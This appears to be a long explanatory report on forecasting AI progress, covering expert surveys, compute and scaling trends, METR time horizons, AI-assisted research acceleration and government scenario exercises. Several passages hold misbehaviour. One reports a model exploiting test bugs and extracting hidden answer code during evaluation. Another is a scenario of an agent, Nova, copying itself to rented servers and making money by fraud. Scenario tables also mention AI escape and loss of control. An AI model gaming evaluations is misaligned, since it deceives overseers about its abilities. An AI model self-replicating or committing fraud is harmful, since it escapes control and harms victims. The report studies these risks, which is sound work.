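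Some experts had better information. Optimists on the panel cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Another expert cited the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to the problems. The DeepMind claim was more accurate than corporate boasts usually are. It was right about the problem and nearly right about the date, though a different company solved it first.

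Metaculus users did better than the panel, on slightly different questions. Around December 2024, they gave a 40% probability on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* Soon afterwards, they gave 58% on *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* If the two are independent, multiplying them gives about a 23% chance of a solution by AI before 2028. That is more than twice the panel's figure, and Metaculus users had eight months less evidence.

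### What the panel expected in 2026

The panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked again about AI's effect on society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts expected a somewhat larger effect than they had in 2025. On a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture, their average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

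The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40%. By rough interpolation from the panel's other figures, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
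| The same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Volunteers forecasting 2025 (AI Futures Project) | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus users (Sarma and colleagues) | A system passes a set of concrete tests | About 2030 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

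Definitions explain only some of this spread. The panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person, so AGI should arrive before HLMI. Yet in 2026 the panel gave it a later date than AI researchers had given HLMI in 2023. The forecasters also differ, since people who volunteer to forecast AI for fun are likely to be unusually impressed by it, while experts recruited for their standing in economics or policy may not be.

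The same survey included a question about the longest software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI could complete 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May the testing organisation METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth that the experts had expected over eight months appeared in less than three weeks.

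The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth survey, which asked about catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracies. It also asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can also make forecasts, thousands of them in an afternoon, but their accuracy is hard to test. If a researcher asks a model about an election that has already happened, the result may be in its training data, or the model may find it in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent work, casts doubt on several claims that models have matched superforecasters, because the supporting studies relied on questions about past events.

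ForecastBench, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids the problem by asking only about future events. It compares models and people by a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 0.131, GPT-4.5 (February 2025) scored 0.101, and superforecasters scored about 0.081. The square roots of these scores give typical errors of about 36 percentage points for GPT-4, 32 for GPT-4.5 and 28 for the superforecasters.

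In late 2025 the institute extended the trend in the best models' scores and projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The projection assumes that the last few points are no harder to gain than the earlier ones.

In February 2026 the institute reported when superforecasters expected AI to beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the summary made them sound much more "bullish" about AI than they were. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. It says that people and AI forecast best together.

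Metaculus runs a different test, in which automated forecasters, or bots, compete with a panel of professionals, the site's best human forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bots lost in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points. A 20-point gap means that the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 82% of the probability the professionals did. In 2026 the professionals were still ahead of every individual bot on the site's leaderboard.

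Surprisingly, the gap did not shrink as the models improved. However, the questions change every quarter, and the margins of error are wide enough that the true gap may have been steady. ForecastBench and Metaculus also use different kinds of questions. ForecastBench includes many about economic and other statistics, where a model can do well by calculating from past data. Metaculus has more questions that depend on reading the news and judging what people will do.

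### From months to decades

Nearly all the evidence that some people forecast well comes from questions settled within about a year, but governments most want them to forecast AI in 2040 or 2060.

There is a reasonable case that short-term forecasting skill carries over to longer periods. Good forecasters look up how often similar things have happened, break a question into parts and change their minds in small steps. These habits are also useful for forecasts beyond 12 months. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists had done better than generalists. Where expertise had not helped with short forecasts, accuracy fell faster as the period grew. At least in slow-moving subjects, short-term skill seems to be some indication of long-term skill.

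But the specialists had no such advantage at predicting changes to national borders, and Tetlock's earlier work on political experts found that their accuracy fell towards chance within about five years. Starting from the historical rate and adjusting a little is excellent practice when not much changes, but AI changes quickly. This approach probably explains why superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% probability of winning a gold medal at the Olympiad, when people who knew the field gave it nearly four times that.

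Short-term questions may not test what people disagree about. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* divided participants in the 2025 exercise by whether they expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The two groups predicted that year's benchmark results about equally well. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

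This makes sense if both sides expect scores to rise but disagree about what will follow. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks large gains on benchmarks may soon lead to AI that transforms research. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects the wider effects to take decades. Even a perfect forecast of next year's scores would not show which of them is right.

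In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. When the organisers later scored the short-term questions, they found that the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried than the others. The superforecasters did poorly on the AI questions, underestimating how soon a machine would pass a mathematics test, but this does not show that their estimate of extinction risk was too low.

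Questions with several deadlines partly address this problem. The expert panel has forecasts from the same people on the same subjects for 2027, 2030 and 2040. From 2031, researchers will be able to check whether the people whose forecasts for 2027 were most accurate also did best for 2030, which would be much more relevant evidence than a record of forecasting elections or oil prices.

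## Forecasting AI from trends in computing power and performance, 2018 to 2026

Other forecasters have treated AI more like solar panels or chips, measuring something that grows steadily and extending the curve. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated that the training compute of the largest AI systems, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train each one, had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They gave several reasons to think this growth could continue.

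Growth in training compute slowed almost at once. If it had continued at the same rate, the largest systems of mid-2020 would have used about 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from late 2017 that had used the most of any system charted. GPT-3, one of the largest systems of 2020, used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Part of the early growth had come from researchers' one-time move from a couple of graphics chips to thousands.

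### The measured inputs

Researchers now have longer records. The table gives estimates from 2024 for the largest models.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 to 5 times |
| Cost of a training run | 2.4 times |
| Operations per dollar of hardware | about 1.4 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3 times |

Higher spending and cheaper hardware together account for growth of about 3.4 times a year. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs.

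Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency, the compute saved by better methods, by measuring how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one's performance. The estimated threefold gain each year means that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. Multiplying the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency gives the growth in "effective compute", which is 12 to 15 times a year on these figures.

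Multiplying the two inputs works only if they are independent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10% in a small training run and makes a very large run four times as efficient. A researcher who measured the method in small runs would miss nearly all of its value, and one who used large runs would attribute to algorithms alone a gain that also required more compute.

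### Scaling laws

Scaling laws connect these inputs to performance. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to hundreds of training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of word fragments it is trained on. The 1.69 is the loss due to the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations.

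Training a model with 70 billion adjustable values on 1.4 trillion word fragments takes about 6 × 10²³ operations and gives a loss of 1.94. Making the model and its training data both ten times larger multiplies the compute by 100 and lowers the loss to 1.81. Curves relating loss to compute can be very reliable. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

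But a loss of 1.81 does not show whether the model can write a legal contract. Loss also does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who led the first well-known study of scaling laws, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 models whose weights anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Among models with the same loss, a measure of error in predicting text, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best scores overall rose by 13.3. About half of the progress (between 35% and 75%, given the margin of error) therefore came from something other than better prediction of text. The result may not hold for the leading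 private models.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used compute trends to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI. The four-step model in her draft report became the most influential of its kind.

Cotra began by estimating the compute needed to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew this figure, so she based her estimates on biology. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so one lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to estimates between these two, which used scaling laws to calculate how much training a neural network the size of a brain would need. Her median estimate was roughly 10³⁵ operations. She assumed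 that better algorithms would halve this requirement every two to three years.

She then assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and that this number would double every 2.5 years.

She assumed that somebody would be willing to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, and that this amount would double every two years until it reached 1% of the American economy.

The last step compares the compute somebody could afford with the compute required. The table shows a simplified version of this comparison, in which the compute required halves every three years and the economy grows 3% a year.

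| Year | Operations per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable operations | Required operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| 2040 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ | 10³³ |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁰ | $510 billion | 2 × 10³² | 10³² |

The affordable amount of computing power passes the required amount in about 2049. Cotra used a probability distribution for the required amount and got a median year of about 2050.

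In 2022 she moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 and gave a 15% chance of it by 2030, mainly because she now thought less capable AI would be enough to transform the world. In her view, it would be enough for AI to speed up research, including AI research, and companies might be able to train such AI mostly on short tasks such as programming.

Her forecast of compute was good. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok 4, probably the largest training run of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, against the 4 × 10²⁶ in the table. But she expected algorithms to improve much more slowly than they did. Halving the compute requirement every three years cuts it by a factor of about 3 over five years, while halving it every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 180.

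The requirement of 10³⁵ operations also looks too high, because AI already proves famous conjectures and does part of the work of AI research, though no company has come within a factor of a million of that figure. Nobody can yet judge the forecast date of 2050, because transformative AI has not arrived.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected in 2021 that a brain and a computer program use computation so differently that we can learn little about one from the other. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar calculation in 1988 and expected human-level machines around 2010. Cotra's defenders replied that her estimates covered 17 powers of ten and were meant to rule out extreme views, not to find an exact date. That is a fair defence of the range, but readers mostly remembered her median estimate.

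### How METR measures a time horizon

METR extrapolates AI performance directly, so it doesn't have to estimate how much compute human-level AI needs. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

METR collected more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of them as fast as they could, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then gave each AI system six attempts at every task. Finally, it fitted a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

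p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which p equals 50%. If h is five hours and b is 0.7, the system has about a 76% chance at a one-hour task and a 27% chance at a 20-hour task.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system has an even chance at every two-hour task. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

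### Extending the curve through 2026

In late 2025 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR (2026) calculated in January that the long-run doubling time was 196 days, or about six and a half months. Since about 2023 the doubling time had been closer to four months.

If the horizon starts at 5 hours in November 2025 and doubles every d months, it is 5 × 2^(t/d) hours after t months. Reaching a 40-hour task, a full working week, takes three doublings. That would take 21 months, until August 2027, if each doubling takes seven months, or 12 months, until November 2026, if each takes four.

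On 14 January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. She started from the long-run trend and raised her estimate slightly in case the faster trend was real. By 5 March she had abandoned that forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she explains that METR had measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only ten weeks after Opus 4.5. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

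METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every 3.6 months.

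| Forecast of the longest horizon at the end of 2026 | Hours |
|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 18 |
| Cotra, January | 24 (80% chance of less than 40) |
| Doubling every four months | 48 |
| Cotra, March | more than 100 |
| METR's measurement in November | about 40 |

The four-month trend was about right. Cotra's January forecast was too low, though the result is at the edge of her range. Her correction in March looks too large. She made it after concluding from one fast jump between two models that the whole curve was steeper.

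The comparison isn't exact, because METR measured the five hours and the 40 hours with different sets of tasks.

### What the time horizon leaves out

For much of 2026, METR had too few hard tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. Its 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks in the set took a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. Some of the human times were also guesses. In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

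Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the test, and in one task it extracted hidden code that contained the answer. METR found that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored those attempts.

Task length may also stop being a useful measure when tasks are very long. Cotra argues that few projects need a year of continuous thought, because people divide most of them into pieces that take a few weeks. If so, a system that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage much larger projects by delegating to copies of itself, and a longer horizon would add little. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a project is itself hard.

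The human times come from people who were new to the task, such as a recently hired employee would be, so a 40-hour horizon does not correspond to a week's work by somebody who knows the project. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR included some less tidy ones in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff did not find a single one useful. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own daily work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

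In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant and the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, real work would lag the chart by about 18 months, which would delay the chart's forecasts but hardly refute them. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, and if so, the chart is much less useful for predicting when AI will be able to do a particular job.

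### The evidence that progress sped up

Epoch AI had already found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The growth sped up roughly when companies introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. A related Epoch AI analysis found acceleration in three of four measures of capability and none in the fourth.

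METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes another possible change in the rate of progress. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's model improvement, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

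Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify much of this. METR took no payment for the study.

Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the study. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates how much AI must be helping individual researchers if these figures are right. If half of normal progress comes from larger training runs and half from better algorithms, and training runs grow as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

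Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple economic model,

progress in algorithms = (labour)^0.5 × (computers for experiments)^0.5

With the same number of computers, tripling the left side of the equation takes nine times as much labour. Cotra rounds this up to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

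More direct measurements give smaller estimates. In July, METR (2026) started from an eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's researchers produced. If coding used to take half their time, the same kind of formula implies 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which people made a training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. This 1.8-fold speed-up is relative to working with Opus 4.6, so the gain over working without AI would presumably be larger.

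Researchers may no longer be able to measure that gain properly. METR began a trial in August 2025 in which developers did some tasks with AI and some without. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and that their absence probably made the measured benefit too small.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous blogger, suggests that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a further acceleration across the field, progress at the leading edge should have sped up twice, but each company seems to have sped up only once.

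This explanation fits the public data well, and METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. The two accounts differ most about 2027, because a new training method gives a company one lasting increase in speed, while help from AI should keep growing as the models improve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI is helping but attributes less than half of the acceleration to it. If AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has good reason to buy more computers for experiments, and those computers account for some of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a separate budget. The split between AI and computers is partly a matter of accounting, because the company would have bought fewer computers without the AI. It still matters in practice, since a government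 could slow this kind of progress by limiting computers for research.

### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

Until 2026, outsiders often estimated a new model's ability from the size of its training run. On 4 December Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capability, although he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the best models in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

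Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2022. If training compute had grown four to five times a year since, the largest runs of 2026 would have taken well over 10²⁷. Most Claude models were therefore trained with at most a tenth of the compute the trend implies. Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions, and other companies keep their figures secret.

Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). If he is right, compute is becoming less useful for forecasting. Outside analysts can estimate compute from purchases of chips and electricity, but progress in algorithms is harder for them to measure.

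### When the trend itself changes

Farmer and Lafond's error formula treats the true trend as constant, so its ranges are too narrow if the trend changes. Suppose a forecaster expects time horizons to double every seven months, but they start doubling every 3.5 months instead. After one year her forecast is too low by a factor of about 3.3, and after two years by a factor of about 11.

More data can make this worse. A longer record narrows her range of uncertainty, but it also includes more years at the old rate, so she becomes more confident in the wrong number.

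The problem is harder still if progress speeds up further progress. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, the first three take 4, 3.6 and 3.2 months, or 10.8 in total, compared with 12 at a constant rate. METR's measurements are too noisy to distinguish these two cases after a year. But the shrinking intervals add up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, by which time the formula gives an infinite horizon.

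No real process does that, because something runs short. Good ideas become harder to find, and experiments take time and computers. A forecaster would have to know when these limits begin to matter. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

Forecasts that include this feedback are very sensitive to new evidence. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, try to estimate when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August 2026, the forecaster with the earliest estimate saw an even chance of this before 2029. METR's report alone then moved their dates by a year or more, although most of its best evidence was redacted. Five days after it came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines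 Update* that all the forecasters now considered 2027 likely, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down.

### How AI differs from solar panels and chips

AI has no natural unit of output like the watt or the inflation-adjusted dollar, which are the same in 1980 and 2026. Epoch's index combines tests using a statistical method, and a different choice of tests might change "twice as fast" to 1.4 times as fast or show no acceleration. This is probably why one of Epoch's four measures showed none. Hours of human work are easier to interpret, but they depend on which people METR paid and which tasks it gave them.

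AI tests also stop measuring progress once scores approach the maximum, a problem that physical units such as watts don't have. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately. Someone who extended the curve in 2025 would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. Sarma and colleagues write that leading tests often reach this point within two years. Researchers then switch to a harder test, so forecasters have to construct the long-run trend by combining results from several tests.

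Computers, unlike solar panels, can help design better versions of themselves. Engineers have used them to design chips since the 1960s, yet progress in chips stayed fairly steady for decades, so a product can contribute to its own improvement without explosive progress. Progress probably stayed steady because chip design was only part of the work, and people still had to build ever more expensive factories. Better AI algorithms need no new factories, although testing them requires a great deal of computing.

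### Have trends beaten the experts?

Defenders of trend forecasts can accept all of these problems and still argue that the curves have done better than expert opinion, and some evidence supports them. In April 2026, AI could manage 1.5-hour tasks at an 80% success rate. Doubling every seven months from that point would give 3.4 hours by December, and doubling every four months would give 6.4. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast 3.4 hours, matching the slower trend, but METR's measurements had nearly reached that level by May, so the panel's forecast was almost certainly too low.

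Formal backtests of AI trends are rare. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on past data. They then forecast that by the start of 2026 the best AI systems would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best published score was about 81%, so the forecast was slightly too high. This shows that trend forecasts of AI do not always underestimate progress.

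Experts were also cautious about predicting acceleration. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20.5% chance of a threefold speed-up and the median superforecaster gave 18%, even if AI had already beaten human researchers at month-long open-ended projects. A doubling at one company a year later makes those numbers look low, but doesn't prove them wrong. Anyone who had extended the existing trend would have forecast no acceleration.

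The record therefore supports using trends to forecast scores on a known test one or two years ahead, but gives little support to trend forecasts of AGI. Forecasters of AGI must also judge what level of performance is enough, and their choice can move the date by decades. Cotra chose a number of operations, and others choose a time horizon of a month or a year.

A trend forecast also depends on which years the forecaster fits. The 2018 calculation used six years of rapid growth and failed within three. In January 2026 a forecaster could have defended the seven-month trend because it had more data behind it, or the four-month trend because it was more recent. The seven-month trend implied 18 hours by the end of the year and the four-month trend implied 48, and she could not have chosen between them from the data alone.

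## Scenarios, role-play games and new Delphi studies on advanced AI, 2017 to 2026

A scenario planner can consider both the four-month and seven-month trends in AI time horizons by describing a world for each, adding one in which progress stops, and asking whether a plan would work in all three. Governments and think tanks have published several sets of scenarios for advanced AI, and researchers have explored the subject through role-play games and new Delphi studies.

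### Building scenarios from yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, built its scenarios of advanced AI between August 2024 and April 2025 and has explained its method in detail. The team first listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then dropped those that mattered mainly through another factor on the list. A global recession, for example, would affect AI mostly by cutting companies' funding, and job losses would mostly depend on what AI could do.

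Nine factors remained, and the team turned each into a yes-or-no question. Three concern the technology: whether AI agents can reliably do ordinary office tasks, whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast, and whether anyone knows how to make very capable systems share their developers' goals. Two concern misuse: whether safeguards prevent it on a large scale, and whether anyone can download very large models. The other four concern competition: whether one developer is at least a year ahead of the rest, whether America's lead over China is shorter than a year, whether the two governments are in an AI arms race, and whether at least 20 countries have agreed to binding limits.

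Nine questions with two answers each have 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG describes four rules for discarding some of them:

- If AI can't speed up AI research much, it hardly matters whether anyone can align very capable systems, so the team ignored that question.
- Without an international agreement, one developer can't be a year ahead of everyone while the US is less than a year ahead of China.
- The American and Chinese governments won't start an AI arms race unless AI can speed up AI research.
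- If very powerful models are free to download, people will misuse them on a large scale.

Applying all four rules leaves 210 combinations. The team reduced these to about ten storylines through discussion, and 20 outside experts commented on the drafts. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells the final stories year by year.

| Scenario | What sets it off | Two endings |
|---|---|---|
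| The Plateau | Good training data runs out, and larger models bring little improvement | Cheap local AI that people trust, or open models that criminals use for cyberattacks |
| Big AI | Three American companies control most of the market | Digital workers raise both growth and unemployment, or the companies force governments to drop regulations |
| Diplomacy | In late 2027 an AI system escapes and copies itself | Worldwide licensing of advanced AI, or a pause that breaks down |
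| Arms Race | The American and Chinese governments compete | War over Taiwan, or a long standoff |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research | A "cognitive revolution", or loss of control |

The method relied mostly on judgement, though it looks mechanical at first, and the reduction from 210 to ten relied on judgement entirely. Some of the rules are also debatable. For example, two governments might start a race because they expect AI to speed up research, long before it does. CFG admits that powerful open models could turn out to be fairly harmless, but it left that future out because misuse is more relevant to policy. Its scenarios may therefore make such models look more dangerous than the team believes they are.

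The last step is to test a plan against the scenarios, such as a European government's plan to run its public services on models it can download and control. In the better ending of the Plateau, this works well and costs little. In the worse one, hackers use the same kind of model to attack town councils and small companies, and nobody can recall a model once it is on the internet. In Big AI, three companies threaten to leave Europe if it tightens data protection, so the government could fall back on its own models, even if they are worse. The plan looks worth keeping, but the government should pay for better cyber defences before it starts.

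A detailed story can also show where no one has been given responsibility. In Diplomacy, a user tells an agent called Nova to make money quickly by trading cryptocurrency. Nova copies itself to rented servers and raises about $140,000, mainly through fraud. A non-profit group notices before the company does. Officials who read the story can ask who in their own country would notice, and who could order the servers shut down.

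### The British and OECD scenarios

Britain's first official set of scenarios was produced quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) used much the same method as CFG. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations, consistency checks left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June 2026, is a complete rewrite that treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

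Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD. Their scenarios differ only in how fast AI improves. They score nine abilities, from language to handling objects, on a scale of 1 to 5. They also describe variants, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", in which some abilities lag behind others.

| Exercise | What varies | Slowest future for 2030 | Fastest future for 2030 |
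|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | Capability, access, safety, use, world politics | AI improves more slowly than many expected and investors lose interest | Highly capable general systems that nobody can fully evaluate |
| OECD, evidence to October 2025 | Speed of progress | AI stays roughly as it was in 2025 | AI matches or surpasses people at thinking tasks |
| UK, 2026 | The same five as in 2023, plus jobs | AI beats people at a minority of thinking tasks | AI beats experts at virtually all of them |

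These exercises share people and data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Hobbs and Docherty contributed to CFG's scenarios, and Hobbs also advised on the British update. CFG's experts included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario. Several of the exercises rely on METR's time horizons.

The three official exercises and CFG give no probabilities. The Government Office for Science argues that some uncertainty is too deep for probabilities to resolve. It wants officials to consider every scenario, and a scenario labelled "5%" would probably get little attention.

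But a department with a limited budget has to judge how likely each scenario is. Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million and would save £1 billion, but only in the fastest scenario. It is worth buying if that scenario has more than a 10% chance. Officials who don't estimate the chance still imply that it is above or below 10% when they decide, and nobody can check an unstated estimate afterwards.

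Britain's health department made such a choice when it adapted the 2026 scenarios. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the three faster futures, reasoning that its main problem was how to deploy the technology. This makes the exercise simpler, but it leaves out the test that some health plans need most, which is whether they would still work if AI progressed more slowly. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. A health service that had followed this advice would have been short of staff when AI failed to meet his forecast, and years later British hospitals still had too few radiologists.

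### Which scenarios late 2026 resembles

In the OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario, AI in 2030 can do tasks that take a person hours. In "Progress Slows" it can do tasks that take hours or days, and in "Progress Continues" it can do many tasks that take a month. METR's measurement of about 40 hours in November 2026 already matches "Progress Slows", at least in software. A working month of about 170 hours is roughly two more doublings away. AI would reach it around mid-2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in early 2028 if each takes seven.

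So the first scenario had failed for software within nine months of publication, and the second looks too slow. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's progress, because METR's headline figure requires only a 50% success rate and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. The OECD's scenarios also cover social skills and robots, where AI is further behind. For now, "Progress Continues" is the best match. If AI has doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic, as METR estimated, events may be moving towards "Progress Accelerates".

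The slowest of the British scenarios published in 2026 also became outdated quickly. In it, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and completes technical tasks that would take a person days, but has little ability to produce new insights. The proofs of the Navier–Stokes result and the Riemann hypothesis came within five months of the scenario's publication. Its view of jobs still looks reasonable in some fields. In Chinese translation, for example, the use of machines is widespread and the workforce has kept growing.

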